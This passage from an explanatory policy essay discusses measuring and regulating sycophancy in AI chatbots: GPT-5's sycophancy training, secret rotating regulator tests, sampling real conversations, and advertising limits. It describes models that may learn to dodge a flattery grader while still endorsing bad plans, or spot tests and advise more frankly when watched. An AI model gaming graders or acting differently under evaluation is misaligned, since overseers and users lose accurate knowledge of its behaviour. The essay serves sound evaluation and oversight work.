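OpenAI took the second approach with GPT-5, released in August 2025. It scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations typical of real use, and trained the model to improve that score. In the company's first measurements of real use, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with a recent version of GPT-4o. These falls were similar to those in its tests before release. Other parts of the training also changed, so training on the sycophancy score may not explain the whole improvement.

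Once a company trains a model to lower a score, that score becomes a less reliable test of the model. An auditor who knew which readings the engineers would recheck could measure those carefully and invent the rest. Similarly, a model might learn to avoid the phrases its grader counts as flattery while still endorsing bad plans. An outside evaluator should therefore use cases and graders that were not used in training.

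Users can tell whether an answer was clear or rude, so their feedback is still useful. Medicare kept the rest of its patient survey when it stopped counting the pain questions towards hospital payments. An AI company could likewise let users rate how clearly the chatbot explained something and have experts judge whether the advice was sound.

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI also promised to hold back a new version if testers had serious concerns about its behaviour, even when users liked it, though the company still makes that decision itself.

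### The same test for every new version

A regulator could send the same simulated clients to every new version of a chatbot before release. France's regulator could afford only 145 visits, which is too few to detect small changes. Suppose one version of an adviser withholds a needed warning in 5% of cases and the next in 8%. With 145 cases for each version, the standard error of the difference is

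√(0.05 × 0.95 / 145 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 145) = 2.9 percentage points

so a rise of three points could easily be chance. With 1,000 cases for each, the standard error falls to 1.1 points, and chance would seldom produce such a rise. Each case would need several rounds of argument from the simulated client, since models may give way only after a user persists.

The regulator would have to keep many of the cases secret and replace them regularly, or developers could train their models to pass. Keeping some cases the same would let the regulator compare versions of a model over time.

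Secrecy does not help if the model can tell it is being tested. The warning in Jinan could affect how doctors treated every patient, because any patient might have been an actor. In New Jersey, clinicians who suspected an actor did no better than the others, though most never said whether they had suspected one. Anthropic's tests of its Claude models suggest that AI models may be better at spotting tests. A model that spots one may give franker advice than ordinary users get.

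A similar problem arose in Gujarat, where plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day. The researchers therefore sent engineers unannounced and measured pollution again months after the audits had ended. The nearest equivalent for AI would be for an independent team to grade a random sample of real conversations, with users' consent and their names removed. Because the conversations are real, the model would have no test to detect. But people who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who don't, and may leave out their most private questions.

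### Limits on advertising

Banning advertisements in AI advice would be the closest equivalent of Britain's ban on commissions. A Utah law passed in 2025 sets milder limits. It allows a mental health chatbot to promote a product only if it clearly labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsor, and it bars the company from using what people tell the chatbot to choose which advertisements they see. When OpenAI announced its advertising test in January 2026, it said it would keep advertisements away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. The next month Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertisements, but companies can drop such promises when they need the money.

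A useful ban would have to cover more than labelled advertisements. The commission on the technology fund does harm by influencing the recommendation, and a company could take a referral fee for each sale without showing an advertisement. A retailer can profit from recommending its own goods without any outside payment. A rule could instead forbid any payment that depends on which product the chatbot recommends, while allowing advertisements unrelated to the conversation.

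As in Britain, people with little money could lose out. If a chatbot's maker loses the $10 a year it earns from advertising to each free user and can't replace that income, it may limit the free version or start charging for it. Subscribers would still get flattering answers if flattery kept them subscribing.
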